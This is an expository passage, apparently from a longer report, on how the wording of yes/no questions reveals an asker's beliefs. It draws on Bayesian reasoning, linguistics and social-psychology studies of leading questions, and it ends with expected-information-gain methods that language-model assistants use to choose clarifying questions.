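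A listener can also notice a speaker's belief and reject it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, people who were better at working out a writer's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to judge that the group treated as the standard had more natural skill. But in the experiment about girls and boys, the effect was weaker among people who said these sentences had influenced their judgment, perhaps because they recognized the stereotype and discounted it.

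These experiments all used statements, but the argument applies to any choice between wordings, including questions. "Is it duplicates?" and "Is it something other than duplicates?" are information equivalent only if the assistant's choice between them is unrelated to anything the user might want to know, such as which reading the assistant favours.

### Working back from the question to the belief

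Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should infer from a question:

P(belief | question) ∝ P(question | belief) × P(belief)

P(belief) is the listener's estimate, before hearing the question, of how likely the asker is to hold a particular belief. P(question | belief) is the chance that someone with that belief would ask this question in these words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies the two numbers for each possible belief and then scales the results to add up to 1. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) use the same rule in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* for a listener who hears an argument, such as the prosecution's case in a trial. Their listener estimates how likely the speaker was to make that argument by imagining what the speaker would have said in different circumstances.

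Suppose an assistant asks "It's A, right?", where A is one reading of the request. Before hearing the question, the listener thinks the assistant's probability for A is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The chances of the assistant using these words, in the third column, are made up for illustration.

| Assistant's probability for A | Listener's initial probability | Chance of "It's A, right?" | Product | Listener's updated probability |
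|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The listener first estimated the assistant's probability for A at 0.5, the average of the three possibilities. The estimate is now 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.82.

Only the ratios between the chances in the third column matter. If the assistant used the phrase a tenth as often in every case, the estimate would still rise to 0.82, so a rare phrase can reveal as much as a common one. If the assistant says something else, the estimate falls to about 0.40, so the absence of the phrase is also informative, though less so.

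If the assistant added "right?" mostly out of habit, so that the chances were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the estimate would rise only to 0.59.

The 0.82 is an estimate of what the assistant believes, and doesn't make A correct. A user who knows what they want can say that the assistant is wrong. But if the user is unsure, for example about whether two similar entries refer to the same customer, they might reasonably treat the assistant's apparent belief as evidence.

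### Why it matters how the asker chooses

Besides the wording, the listener can take into account the assistant's policy for choosing questions.

If an assistant always asks the question with the highest EIG, and its best alternative to "Is it A?" would yield 0.8 bits, it will ask about A only if its probability for A is between about 24% and 76%. Of the three possibilities in the table, only 0.5 is in that range. The listener's estimate is still 0.5, as it was before the question, but the listener now knows that the assistant is undecided and not nearly sure of A or nearly sure against it.

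Another assistant might always check its most likely reading. If there are only two readings, A and B, it will ask "Is it A?" when A is ahead and, say, half the time when the two are tied. From this assistant, the same question raises the listener's estimate to about 0.77. If the listener thinks the two policies are equally common and doesn't know which one the assistant follows, the estimate is 0.66.

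The most likely reading of a request may still be improbable. If an assistant gives four readings probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 and asks about the most likely one, it is asking about a reading that is probably wrong by its own estimate. An assistant that maximizes expected information gain (EIG) would ask about two readings at once, because that splits the probability 0.52 to 0.48.

An assistant may also ask because a mistake would be serious. With the losses assumed earlier for the folder of old files, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance that the user needed them was between 1% and 90%. If such an assistant asks "Do you still need these files?", the user can infer little about which answer it expects, but the question suggests that it may delete them.

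*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) describes a simulated user who knows how questions are chosen. In the paper's example, a car-shopping website repeatedly offers a user two prices to choose between, to learn how much the user wants to spend. The simulated user assumes that the site picks pairs with high expected information gain (EIG), and looks for the belief under which the pairs shown would be most informative. When the site was fairly sure whether the user was a buyer of cheap used cars or of luxury ones, five pairs were enough to recover a belief close to the site's own. When the site was unsure, the simulated user saw 20 pairs. It couldn't always recover the exact belief, but it could tell which two price ranges the site was considering and that the site was undecided between them.

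The simulated user could then correct a mistake. In one run, the site wrongly favoured the group the user didn't belong to. A user who had inferred nothing from the questions would teach the site by comparing two prices close to the true preference. The user who had inferred the site's belief addressed the error directly, by comparing the true preference with the price the site wrongly expected.

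This method simplifies Bayes' rule. It measures how informative the observed questions would be under each belief, but not how informative the site's other possible questions would have been. An asker who is unsure about everything would find almost any question informative, so the method may attribute too much uncertainty to the asker. Keurulainen and colleagues tested no human participants, though other researchers have used a similar inference in a study with a robot.

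### Questions meant to convey something

An asker who knows that listeners draw inferences from questions can use a question to reveal their own understanding, as well as to learn from the answer. For example, an assistant that is almost certain what the user wants might still ask, "So you want the duplicates removed, and nothing else?" so that the user can check its understanding.

Keurulainen and colleagues describe these possibilities as levels of reasoning. At the simplest level, a person just answers the question. An assistant that models this person chooses questions for the information the answers will provide. A more sophisticated person infers the assistant's beliefs from its questions, and an assistant that anticipates this can choose questions that make its beliefs easy to identify. A person who realizes that the assistant might be choosing questions for either purpose has to work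 out which.

They propose that the person compare two probabilities:

Bayes factor = P(question | asker wants information) / P(question | asker wants to convey something)

Each probability is an average over everything the asker might believe. A value above 1 favours a literal question and a value below 1 favours a rhetorical one. Keurulainen and colleagues give "Is this not how it is?" as an example of a rhetorical question. If its answer is obvious whatever the asker believes, it has almost no EIG, so someone who wanted information would be unlikely to ask it.

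The listener has to combine the Bayes factor with how common each kind of asker is. Suppose an assistant asks a question with an obvious answer, and that an asker who wanted information would ask it 1% of the time and one who wanted to convey something 20% of the time. The Bayes factor is 0.05. If the listener had thought beforehand that the assistant was 50 times more likely to want information, the odds would still be 2.5 to 1 that the question was literal. People who assume that software asks only for data may therefore miss the point of a question meant to show them something.

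### Inferring the asker's goal

A question can also reveal what the asker wants to do with the answer. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) discusses a 1979 study by Herbert Clark in which researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Merchants were more likely to answer just yes or no if the caller had first said "I've got $5 to spend", and more often gave the price if the caller had first said "I want to buy some bourbon".

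In Hawkins and colleagues' model, the questioner has a private goal and tends to ask questions with high expected information gain about it, minus a penalty for asking. An "explicit" answerer addresses only the question as worded, while a "pragmatic" answerer uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely goal from the question and gives an answer that serves it.

Researchers compared two models of how people answer questions with people's actual answers in a guessing game. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates, and the questioner had to find one of them but could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?" The answerer then opened one gate. When the question was "dog?", either dog was a correct answer, but people mostly revealed the poodle. A questioner who wanted the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. The predictions of the pragmatic model, which infers the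 questioner's goal from the choice of question, correlated at 0.95 with people's answers, compared with 0.80 for the explicit model, which considers only the question asked.

The evidence that questioners plan for this inference was weaker. In a second experiment, people looking for the poodle could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?" A questioner who expected a pragmatic answerer should choose "cat?", to signal that the dalmatian wasn't the target. People favored "cat?" overall, but not on their first attempt. So listeners may infer intentions that the questioner didn't plan to reveal.

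In the newer model from *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025), the answerer infers the decision that the questioner faces. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes a questioner who picks a question by considering how much a literal yes or no would improve the decision. The answerer then works back from the question to the decision and chooses the most useful reply. If an assistant asks "Does each customer have a unique email address?", a user might guess that it plans to use the addresses to find duplicates and warn it that some couples share one.

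None of this requires the answerer to know which answer the questioner expects. In the 2015 model, the two wordings about duplicates have the same expected information gain, so the questioner's choice between them depends only on their costs. If the longer wording's cost were one unit higher in the model's formula, the questioner would choose the shorter one about 73% of the time, whatever probability it gave to duplicates. The user would therefore learn nothing about that probability from hearing "Is it duplicates?" instead of "Is it something other than duplicates?"

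The questioner may also name the option it prefers. In *The role of preferred outcomes in determining implicit questioning strategies*, Stevens asks why someone looking for turnips would say "Does Bob's Market sell turnips?" instead of "Where can I get some turnips?" In his model, the shopper prefers Bob's, perhaps because it is cheaper or closer, and the answer to the general question might name another shop. The shopper could think Bob's is unlikely to have turnips and still ask about it first. Similarly, an assistant might ask about duplicates first because they are the easiest problem to fix.

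### Choosing between the positive and the negative form

Van Rooy and Šafářová propose that a speaker choosing between "Is it so?" and "Is it not so?" picks the form for which a yes would be more useful than a no. If the two answers would be about equally useful, the speaker can ask "Is it so or not?"

A yes can be more useful because it brings the speaker closer to a goal. This explains why people use the positive form for requests and invitations, such as "Can you help me carry these boxes?" It also explains why a hospital leaflet asks "Is your child not eating properly?" A yes would point to an illness, which the leaflet is meant to detect. The negative form doesn't mean that the hospital thinks this particular child is eating badly.

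When the speaker only wants information, a yes is more useful if it would be more surprising. Surprise is measured as log₂(1/p), the quantity used in the entropy formula, where p is the probability of the answer. In the original spreadsheet example, the assistant gives empty rows a probability of 0.125, so a yes to "Is it empty rows?" would carry 3 bits and a no only 0.19, which makes the positive form the right one by this rule. If the probability of duplicates is 0.95, a yes to "Is it duplicates?" would carry 0.07 bits and a no 4.32, so a negative question such as "Isn't it duplicates?" is better. This matches a common use of negative questions, since someone who asks "Isn't there a vegetarian restaurant around here?" often thinks there is one.

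EIG can't produce this preference because it averages over both answers, while van Rooy and Šafářová compare the yes with the no. Their rule also depends on how one measures the information in a single answer. Surprise and the fall in entropy, which they say are normally equivalent, give different results for the spreadsheet. Yes and no to "Is it duplicates?" are equally surprising at 1 bit each, which would favour "Is it duplicates or not?" But a yes lowers the assistant's entropy by 1.75 bits and a no by only 0.25, which would favour the plain positive question.

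### Whether a plain positive question leans either way

These accounts differ on what a user should infer from "Is it duplicates?" If the assistant is checking its most likely reading, the question suggests that the assistant expects a yes. Under van Rooy and Šafářová's rule for seeking information, the question suggests that the assistant thinks a no is more likely. In Hawkins and colleagues' 2015 model, choosing the positive form over the negative one doesn't suggest either expectation.

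Part of the conflict disappears when the listener considers timing. If someone comes in with a soaking jacket and a colleague asks "Is it raining?", the colleague has just seen evidence of rain. Van Rooy and Šafářová calculate the surprise from what the colleague believed before seeing the jacket, and conclude that a listener can infer that the colleague had expected no rain. The question can therefore show that the asker used to expect a no and now has reason to suspect a yes.

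Other linguists focus on the evidence available in the situation. Goodhue (2023) describes widely cited conditions from Büring and Gunlogson, under which a plain positive question is acceptable if there is no evidence against what it asks, whether the evidence is neutral or favours a yes. On this view, the user can infer from "Is it duplicates?" only that the assistant hasn't noticed any evidence against duplicates, which is a much weaker signal than an expectation of a yes.

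Tabatowski (2022), in *Preferring to Learn*, argues that evidence isn't enough to explain which form of a question people choose. Suppose an acquaintance at a party takes out a pack of cigarettes and asks "Are you a smoker?" This could be an invitation to go outside for a cigarette. "Are you a non-smoker?" would be an odd way to make the same offer, although the acquaintance has no evidence about the other person's habits in either case. Tabatowski proposes that speakers use a plain question to express a preference, based on their goals, for learning that the thing they ask about is true, if it is. An assistant could have this preference about duplicates whether it put their probability at 0.1 or 0.9.

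Sher and McKenzie's work suggests another reason to doubt that naming a possibility means expecting it. They cite evidence that people tend to phrase "if–then" hypotheses in terms of rare events, because rare events are more informative when they occur. If people choose yes/no questions in the same way, "Is it empty rows?" might suggest that empty rows are unusual, not that the assistant expects them. Experiments that vary the form of the question can test which inference listeners make.

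## How people word questions and what listeners infer

Theories differ on whether a plain question such as "Is it duplicates?" hints at the answer the asker expects. Experiments with English speakers suggest that the plain question is by itself very weak evidence of what the asker expects, whereas "Isn't it duplicates?" is a fairly strong sign that the asker expected a yes. Listeners also draw conclusions from what someone asks about and from hearing the same question twice. All of these studies involved people questioning other people, so they can suggest how users will interpret an assistant's questions, but not whether an assistant's wording reflects its beliefs as a person's does.

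### Six ways to ask the same thing

Suppose an assistant is merging two mailing lists and finds two entries for "J. Smith". It could ask about them in different ways, which linguists distinguish by what the asker believed beforehand and what evidence the asker and listener can now both see, such as two different phone numbers.

| Form | Example | Asker's earlier belief | Evidence in the situation |
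|---|---|---|---|
| Plain positive | "Is this the same customer?" | The asker needn't have one | It favours yes or neither answer |
| "Isn't it" | "Isn't this the same customer?" | The asker expected a yes | It favours no or neither answer |
| "Is it not" | "Is this not the same customer?" | The asker needn't have one | It favours no |
| Tag question | "This is the same customer, isn't it?" | The asker leans towards yes | It needn't favour either answer |
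| Rising statement | "This is the same customer?" | The asker thinks the listener believes it | Usually the listener has said or done something to suggest it |
| "A or B" | "Is this the same customer or a different one?" | The asker needn't favour either | It needn't favour either answer |

The experiments below mostly concern the first three forms. The descriptions of the other three rest more on linguists' judgments about examples.

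### Which form people choose

In *Bias in polar questions*, Domaneschi, Romero and Braun (2017) gave 42 English speakers 30 short picture stories. In one, the speaker needs to know whether there is an early-morning train. In each story, the first picture and caption established what the speaker already believed, and the second gave evidence for a yes, for a no or for neither. Participants then read aloud whichever of four questions sounded most natural, or made up their own.

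| Earlier belief | New evidence | Most common choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | "Is there a train?" | 63% |
| None | For yes | "Is there a train?" | 54% |
| None | For no | "Is there no train?" | 59% |
| Yes | None | "Isn't there a train?" | 65% |
| Yes | For no | "Isn't there a train?" | 67% |
| No | For yes | "Really?! Is there a train?" | 60% |

"Is there no train?" is a question of the "Is it not" type. Another 42 people, tested in German, preferred the equivalent forms in all six situations.

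Applying Bayes' rule to these results gives a rough estimate of what a listener should infer from the wording. When there was no new evidence, participants chose "Isn't there" 65% of the time if the speaker had expected a yes and 16% of the time if the speaker had no expectation. A listener who thinks these two cases equally likely and hears "Isn't there a train?" should put the chance that the speaker expected a yes at about 80%. Hearing the plain question should lower that chance from 50% to 30% or less, because participants chose it at most 27% of the time when the speaker had expected a yes, compared with 63% when the speaker had no expectation.

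But an asker can also use the plain form to keep a belief private. Someone who thinks a colleague, Frege, has reviewed papers for them before can ask "Has Frege reviewed for us?" or "Hasn't Frege reviewed for us?" Both are acceptable, but only the second reveals the belief. Domaneschi and colleagues therefore asked people which question they would choose rather than which were acceptable, and set their stories among friends and peers who would have no reason to hide what they thought.

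An assistant whose developers want it to sound neutral may word its questions like a lawyer in court. In an example from Romero, Arnhold and colleagues, the lawyer can ask "Did you see the culprit hit the victim?" without showing a bias, but "Didn't you see the culprit hit the victim?" would reveal one. If an assistant always uses the "Did you" form, a user can't take that wording as a sign that it expects no particular answer.

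### How natural each form sounds

Domaneschi and colleagues didn't test a speaker who expected a no and had seen no new evidence. This case matters because van Rooy and Šafářová's rule favours the plain form when a yes would be more surprising. Roelofsen, Venhuizen and Weidman Sassoon tested it in *Positive and negative polar questions in discourse* (2013). In their study, 110 people recruited online rated questions in three-picture cartoons from 1 (completely natural) to 7 (completely unnatural).

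In one cartoon, Kate tells Jennifer that she is going to get a cat, a dog or "a pet", depending on the version, and this determines what Jennifer expects. Rose later tells Jennifer what Kate got, and Jennifer asks whether it was a cat. The table gives the average ratings across six such stories when the news was uninformative (here, "Kate got a pet").

| Jennifer's question | Expected a cat | No expectation | Expected a dog |
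|---|---|---|---|
| "Did she get a cat?" | 1.41 | 1.87 | 3.37 |
| "Didn't she get a cat?" | 1.76 | 2.86 | 4.03 |
| "Did she not get a cat?" | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.78 |

Participants found the plain question natural from someone who expected a yes or had no expectation, and less natural from someone who expected a no. This counts against van Rooy and Šafářová's rule, though not decisively. A person who expected a dog would probably ask "Did she get a dog?", so participants may have disliked the choice of animal rather than the form of the question.

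The two studies disagree about "Did she not get a cat?" In the cartoons, where lower ratings were better, it sounded best (2.33) when Jennifer had expected a cat and then heard that Kate had got a dog, and worse (4.19) when she had expected only "a pet". In the picture stories, people favoured this form when the speaker had no earlier belief. Domaneschi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two problems with the cartoons. If Jennifer knows only that Kate wanted a pet and then hears about a dog, nothing prompts a question about a cat. The news about the dog also doesn't strictly rule out a cat. The picture stories avoided both problems, so they are probably the better guide to this form.

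### How people answer each form

Tian and Breheny (2016), in *Representing Polar Questions and Inferring States of Inquiry*, examined answers to yes/no questions in the Switchboard corpus, a collection of American telephone conversations. People answered yes to 54% of plain positive questions and no to 26%, and their answers to the other 20% were unclear. For "Isn't it" questions that checked whether something was true, the figures were 58%, 8% and 33%. Counting only clear answers, people said yes to about 68% of plain questions and 88% of "Isn't it" questions.

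The corpus contained 3,733 plain questions but only 132 "Isn't it" questions. It had just 9 "Is it not" questions, which received one yes, four noes and four unclear answers, too few to support a conclusion. Statements used as questions were much more common than either negative form, at 1,226, or about a quarter of all the yes/no questions.

If people answered reliably, a plain question with a 68% chance of a yes would yield about 0.91 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit from an even split. But the 68% is an average over thousands of questions. If half were even splits and the other half had an 85% chance of a yes, the average would be about the same, but each question in the second half would yield only 0.61 bits. The answers also don't show what the askers expected. People may say yes more often to "Isn't it" questions because those askers had good reasons for their belief, or because the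 wording encouraged agreement.

Tian and Breheny tracked people's eyes as they looked at a picture of an ironed shirt and one of an unironed shirt while hearing questions such as "Has John ironed his father's shirt?" Towards the end of this plain question, people looked at the ironed shirt about 1.6 times as much as the other. They showed no clear preference when the question was negative, as in "Has John not ironed his father's shirt?" So even a plain question can draw attention to the possibility it names, though people may look at a possibility without thinking that the asker expects it.

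### When the context supplies the lean

Some questions reveal a belief only in certain contexts. Goodhue (2022), in *Isn't there more than one way to bias a polar question?*, discusses questions in which the speaker stresses the verb. If one person says "Dinah likes Ivy" and another replies "DOES Dinah like Ivy?", the reply usually suggests that the second person thought Dinah didn't.

Goodhue explains this without giving the stress itself any special meaning. People don't normally ask about something already settled in the conversation. The first speaker's claim would have settled the matter if the second speaker had accepted it, so asking shows that the second speaker hasn't accepted it. If the listener also assumes that the second speaker has an opinion on whether Dinah likes Ivy, that opinion must be that Dinah doesn't.

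The question no longer leans toward one answer if any part of this reasoning fails. Suppose someone asks whether Jill will be at a members' meeting and hears "If she's a member, she will." They can reply "IS she a member?" without suggesting either answer, because nobody has claimed that she is. Someone who knows nothing about a club can also respond to hearing that Jill is a member with "IS she? That's nice!", which expresses surprise rather than disagreement.

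"Isn't she a member?" suggests in every context that the asker already believed she was. In Goodhue's account, the plain question, "Is she a member?", would be more useful to someone with no idea of the answer. An asker who chooses "Isn't she" instead therefore shows that they have an idea of the answer, and the form indicates that it is yes.

Even an unstressed plain question can suggest opposite prior beliefs, depending on the context. Suppose two people are planning a meal, and one says, "Mark made a salad, and Jane baked a pie." If the other asks, "Wait. Is Jane coming?", this suggests that they had thought she wasn't. If Jane is absent and someone says, "Everyone's here, let's go!", the same question suggests that the person asking had thought she was coming.

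Written questions usually carry no stress, so this second kind of example is more relevant to a text assistant. If a user writes "I've already removed all the duplicates" and the assistant asks "Are there any duplicates left?", the user may take the question as doubt, even though the wording would seem fine by itself.

### Choosing questions that fit a hypothesis

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) had female students choose 12 questions from a list of 26 to ask a stranger. Some students were told to find out whether she was an extravert, and others whether she was an introvert. Those testing for extraversion preferred questions suited to a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Those testing for introversion preferred questions such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?"

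The likelihood of the hypothesis had little effect on which questions people chose. In one experiment, 30 students chose questions to test whether a stranger was an extravert. Half read that 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and half read that only 7 were. The first group thought the stranger was more likely to be an extravert, but the two groups chose similar questions. In another experiment, Snyder and Swann offered $25 for the most revealing set of questions, but the pattern didn't change. Only 2 of the 30 students who competed for the prize chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

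A listener could therefore have worked out which hypothesis a student was checking, but not how likely she thought it was. If an assistant behaved the same way, a user could infer from a question about duplicates that the assistant was considering duplicates, but very little about how likely it thought they were.

Critics objected that the students could choose only from a prepared list. In response, *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction* (Swann and Giuliano, 1987) had 49 students write five questions of their own for each trait. The table shows how many of these questions, on average, would indicate each trait if answered yes.

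| Trait the student was checking for | Yes would indicate extraversion | Yes would indicate introversion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 2.25 | 0.83 |

Students mostly asked about extraversion whichever trait they were checking for, perhaps because it is a more comfortable subject, so a single question is weak evidence of the asker's hypothesis. By these figures, hearing a question about extraversion should raise a listener's estimate that the asker is checking for extraversion from 50% to only about 61%.

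In another of Swann and Giuliano's experiments, the strength of a belief did affect which trait people asked about and how much their questions presupposed. The researchers told 68 students that a personality test had identified someone as an extravert or an introvert. Some heard that the test was extremely accurate, and others that it was wrong almost as often as it was right. The students then chose 8 questions from a list of 20. Those who trusted the test picked an average of 4.7 questions that fitted its result and 3.3 that fitted the opposite trait, while those who didn't trust it picked about four of each. Those who trusted it also picked more questions that took the trait for granted, an average of 2.69 compared with 1.79 in the other group. Both groups picked about two milder questions that fitted the result, such as "Do you like to entertain people?" for an extravert.

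### Whether such questions are a mistake

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that a preference for questions that fit a hypothesis is often better understood as a positive test strategy than as a bias. People look where they expect to find what they are checking for, which can be a reasonable way to learn whether they are right.

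The answer to a positive test can still count against the hypothesis. "Do you enjoy parties?" is a positive test for extraversion, and a no makes extraversion less likely. Suppose 90% of extraverts and 20% of introverts would say yes. If the asker starts with even odds that the person is an extravert or an introvert, the question has an expected information gain (EIG) of about 0.40 bits.

The question about livening up a party is worse because it assumes that the person does such things, not because it fits the hypothesis that they are extraverted. An introvert can describe what they would do as well as an extravert can. If both give similar answers, the asker learns nothing about whether the person is introverted or extraverted, but may still think the answer confirmed extraversion.

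Trope and Bassok argued that people prefer diagnostic questions, whose answers best distinguish the hypothesis from its alternative, to questions that are merely likely to confirm it. This is close to preferring questions with high expected information gain (EIG). Swann and Giuliano replied that the two preferences are hard to separate. In a third experiment, they found that just having a hypothesis made evidence that might support it seem more diagnostic. People may therefore try to ask the most informative question and still choose one that favours their hypothesis. These experiments tested people, so they don't show whether language models do the same.

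### What observers learn from a question

People may also treat a question as evidence about the person answering it. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) recorded interviews using Snyder and Swann's questions and played them to male students. Some students heard only the questions, some heard only the answers and some heard both. All the students then rated the interviewee's extraversion from 1 to 7.

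Students who heard only the extravert questions gave the interviewee an average rating of 4.98, those who heard only the introvert questions gave 3.77, and those who heard no recording gave 4.40. The questions had this effect even though the students recognized that the questions were biased. Students who thought the questions were more biased tended to give more extreme ratings.

The students seem to have assumed that the interviewer already knew something about the interviewee. In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl.

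| What students knew about the questions' origin | Rating after extravert questions only | Rating after introvert questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.05 | 3.74 |
| Drawn from a fishbowl | 4.10 | 4.12 |

The effect disappeared when the questions were drawn from a fishbowl, as the formal listener model would predict, because randomly chosen questions can't reflect what the interviewer knows. Similarly, users have little reason to infer anything from an assistant's questions if they think the questions come from a fixed script. But if they think the assistant has analysed their file, they might conclude from "Which of the duplicates should I delete?" that the file contains duplicates, even if the assistant hasn't checked.

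Students who heard the answers were misled even when they knew about the fishbowl. Those who heard both questions and answers rated the interviewee 4.76 after the extravert questions and 3.81 after the introvert ones. The answers were misleading because people tend to go along with a question's premise. Swann and colleagues reanalysed 40 earlier interviews and found that interviewees had accepted the premise 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait in question.

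Leading questions can also briefly change how people see themselves. Swann and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which people answered ten questions about either extraversion or introversion. Afterwards, participants described themselves as having more of the trait they had been asked about. The effect disappeared within several days.

### Asking the same question again

A neutrally worded question can suggest an answer if the listener has already given one. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* (2020), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues had 4- and 5-year-olds guess which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter then asked, in a neutral tone, "Is that your final guess?" and repeated the question. When the experimenter had looked under the cups first, 14 of 22 children switched to the other cup. When the experimenter hadn't looked, and told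 the children so, 7 of 22 switched. In a second experiment with new children, 12 of 18 switched in the first case and 6 of 18 in the second.

If the children had switched only because they were confused or had forgotten their first guess, what the experimenter knew shouldn't have mattered. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the children reasoned about the experimenter. Adults readily tell a child that an answer is right but are more reluctant to say it is wrong. A child who hears neither can therefore take the neutral question as a hint that the guess was wrong, though the hint is informative only if the adult knows the answer.

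Recorded conversations between mothers and young children support this. They included 84 checkable answers that the mother responded to. After a correct answer, mothers asked again 8% of the time and otherwise confirmed it. After a wrong answer, they asked again 35% of the time. Of the answers that led the mother to ask again, 58% were wrong, compared with 24% of all 84. The numbers are small, since mothers asked again only 12 times, but a child who is asked again would be right to reconsider.

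Adults change their answers less readily than 4-year-olds, according to earlier research that Bonawitz and colleagues cite, so these rates don't carry over to an assistant's users, though the reasoning might. A user who has asked for duplicates to be removed and then sees "Do you want the duplicates removed?" may wonder what the assistant has found. The question suggests a problem if the assistant usually goes ahead without asking, but the user can infer nothing about the file if the assistant asks for confirmation before every deletion.

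### Agreement and naming both sides

Survey researchers have measured how much wording can change answers when people have no strong opinion. YouGov, a polling company, randomly gave each Briton in a survey one of three questions about the European Convention on Human Rights. Two were statements to agree or disagree with, each including a reason for its own side. The third simply asked whether the UK should withdraw or stay.

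| Question | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, to control who enters the country | 38% | 41% |
| Remain, to protect human rights | 21% | 61% |
| Withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Giving a reason for leaving nearly doubled support for leaving. Part of the change probably came from people with no firm view, because 32% chose neither side when the question was neutral, compared with 21% and 18% for the one-sided versions. An assistant that gives a reason for one option, as in "Should I remove the duplicates so that your totals are correct?", might get a clearer answer from an undecided user without learning what the user prefers.

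The two one-sided questions also asked for agreement, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the reason from people's general tendency to agree. A second YouGov experiment used questions without such reasons. Of people asked whether they agreed that the government wasn't doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% did. Adding "or disagree" left the figure about the same, at 24%. When the question instead offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". Some of that drop may come from the new middle option rather than from removing the request to agree.

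These results suggest that adding "or not" to a question may do little to make it neutral, and that naming the actual alternatives does more. But the question doesn't also need to explain that people disagree. Yeager and Krosnick (2012), in *Does Mentioning "Some People" and "Other People" in an Opinion Question*, compared two ways of naming both sides in eight experiments within national surveys. A direct question asked, for example, whether the US president should or should not meet the leaders of hostile countries. The longer version first said that some people think the president should and others think the president should not.

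The longer version was meant to make people more comfortable giving an unpopular answer, but the most popular answer still received 73%, compared with 74% for the direct version. Answers to the direct version also fitted people's views on related matters, such as military spending, more closely. The direct version averaged 23 words, compared with 44 for the longer one.

Reversing the usual order of the options, as in "should not or should", didn't significantly change which answer people gave. In direct questions, though, it made their answers less consistent with their other views, perhaps because the unusual order distracted them. "Should I remove the duplicate rows or keep them?" therefore seems a reasonable way for an assistant to name both options. However, most of these surveys were about public policy, and a user who knows what the spreadsheet is for may be harder to sway than someone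 with no settled opinion about a human rights treaty.

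## Algorithms that calculate which question to ask

In the spreadsheet example, the assistant started with four readings and a probability for each, but a real assistant has to come up with the readings itself, think of questions and predict how a user would answer them. Researchers have built systems that do this with a language model and then calculate which question to ask. In guessing games, these systems usually succeed far more often than the same models without the calculation. In the most direct comparison, choosing the question that split the possibilities most evenly produced more than half of the improvement, but full EIG, which also allows for unclear answers, did better. A model or a program played the user in all the tests of these systems, so real users may be harder to question.

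### The common procedure

Most of the systems repeat the same steps:

1. Ask the model for several things the user might mean.
2. Ask it for several candidate questions.
3. For each question, predict the answer that a user with each intent would give.
4. Use these predictions to calculate each question's EIG.
5. Ask the question with the highest EIG.
6. Discard the intents that don't fit the user's answer, or give them less weight.
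7. Stop when one intent remains, when the questions run out or when another question isn't worth asking.

Suppose the model lists the four readings of "clean up this spreadsheet" and the system treats them as equally likely. The system is choosing between two questions. The table gives made-up probabilities that a user with each intent would say yes to each question.

| Intent | "Should I delete any rows?" | "Should it look more professional?" |
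|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Fix formatting | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Correct formulas | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Delete empty rows | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EIG in bits | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Both are even-split questions, but the user's intent almost determines the answer to the first, while the answer to the second remains fairly uncertain. A system that calculates the full EIG would therefore ask the first question, about the rows.

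Choudhury and colleagues discuss earlier systems, including a 2023 system by Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis. It narrowed down a fixed list of items by choosing the question expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy. In 2024, *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, by Hu and colleagues, added a search that looked several questions ahead.

### What can go wrong at each step

The model's list of possible intents may omit the user's real one, as with the customers' names, and sampling more often may not help much. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the answers to two earlier questions, it mostly named a few prominent figures, such as Vincent van Gogh.

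The best question may also be missing from the list of candidates. Cui and colleagues set up a game with 25 cat and dog breeds in which the penalty for each question was 100 times as large if the answer was one particular breed. The best first question was about that breed. Their system asked it when the researchers added it to the list, but did much worse when it could choose only from the model's own suggestions.

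Predicting the answers can be difficult even when all the facts are known. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 931 yes/no questions that people had asked during a version of the board game Battleship. The models could see all the ships. GPT-4o answered 72.8% of the simple questions correctly, but only 60.4% of those that depended on the conversation or the state of the game. People scored 92.8% and 91.9%. When the models reasoned about each question and then wrote a short program to answer it, their accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points. If a model is too sure of its predictions, the system will overestimate the expected information gain (EIG) of vague questions.

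The EIG calculation also needs a probability for each intent, and a model's probabilities may be inconsistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related events. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability, for example by adding up to more than 1. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B's in 1 of 30.

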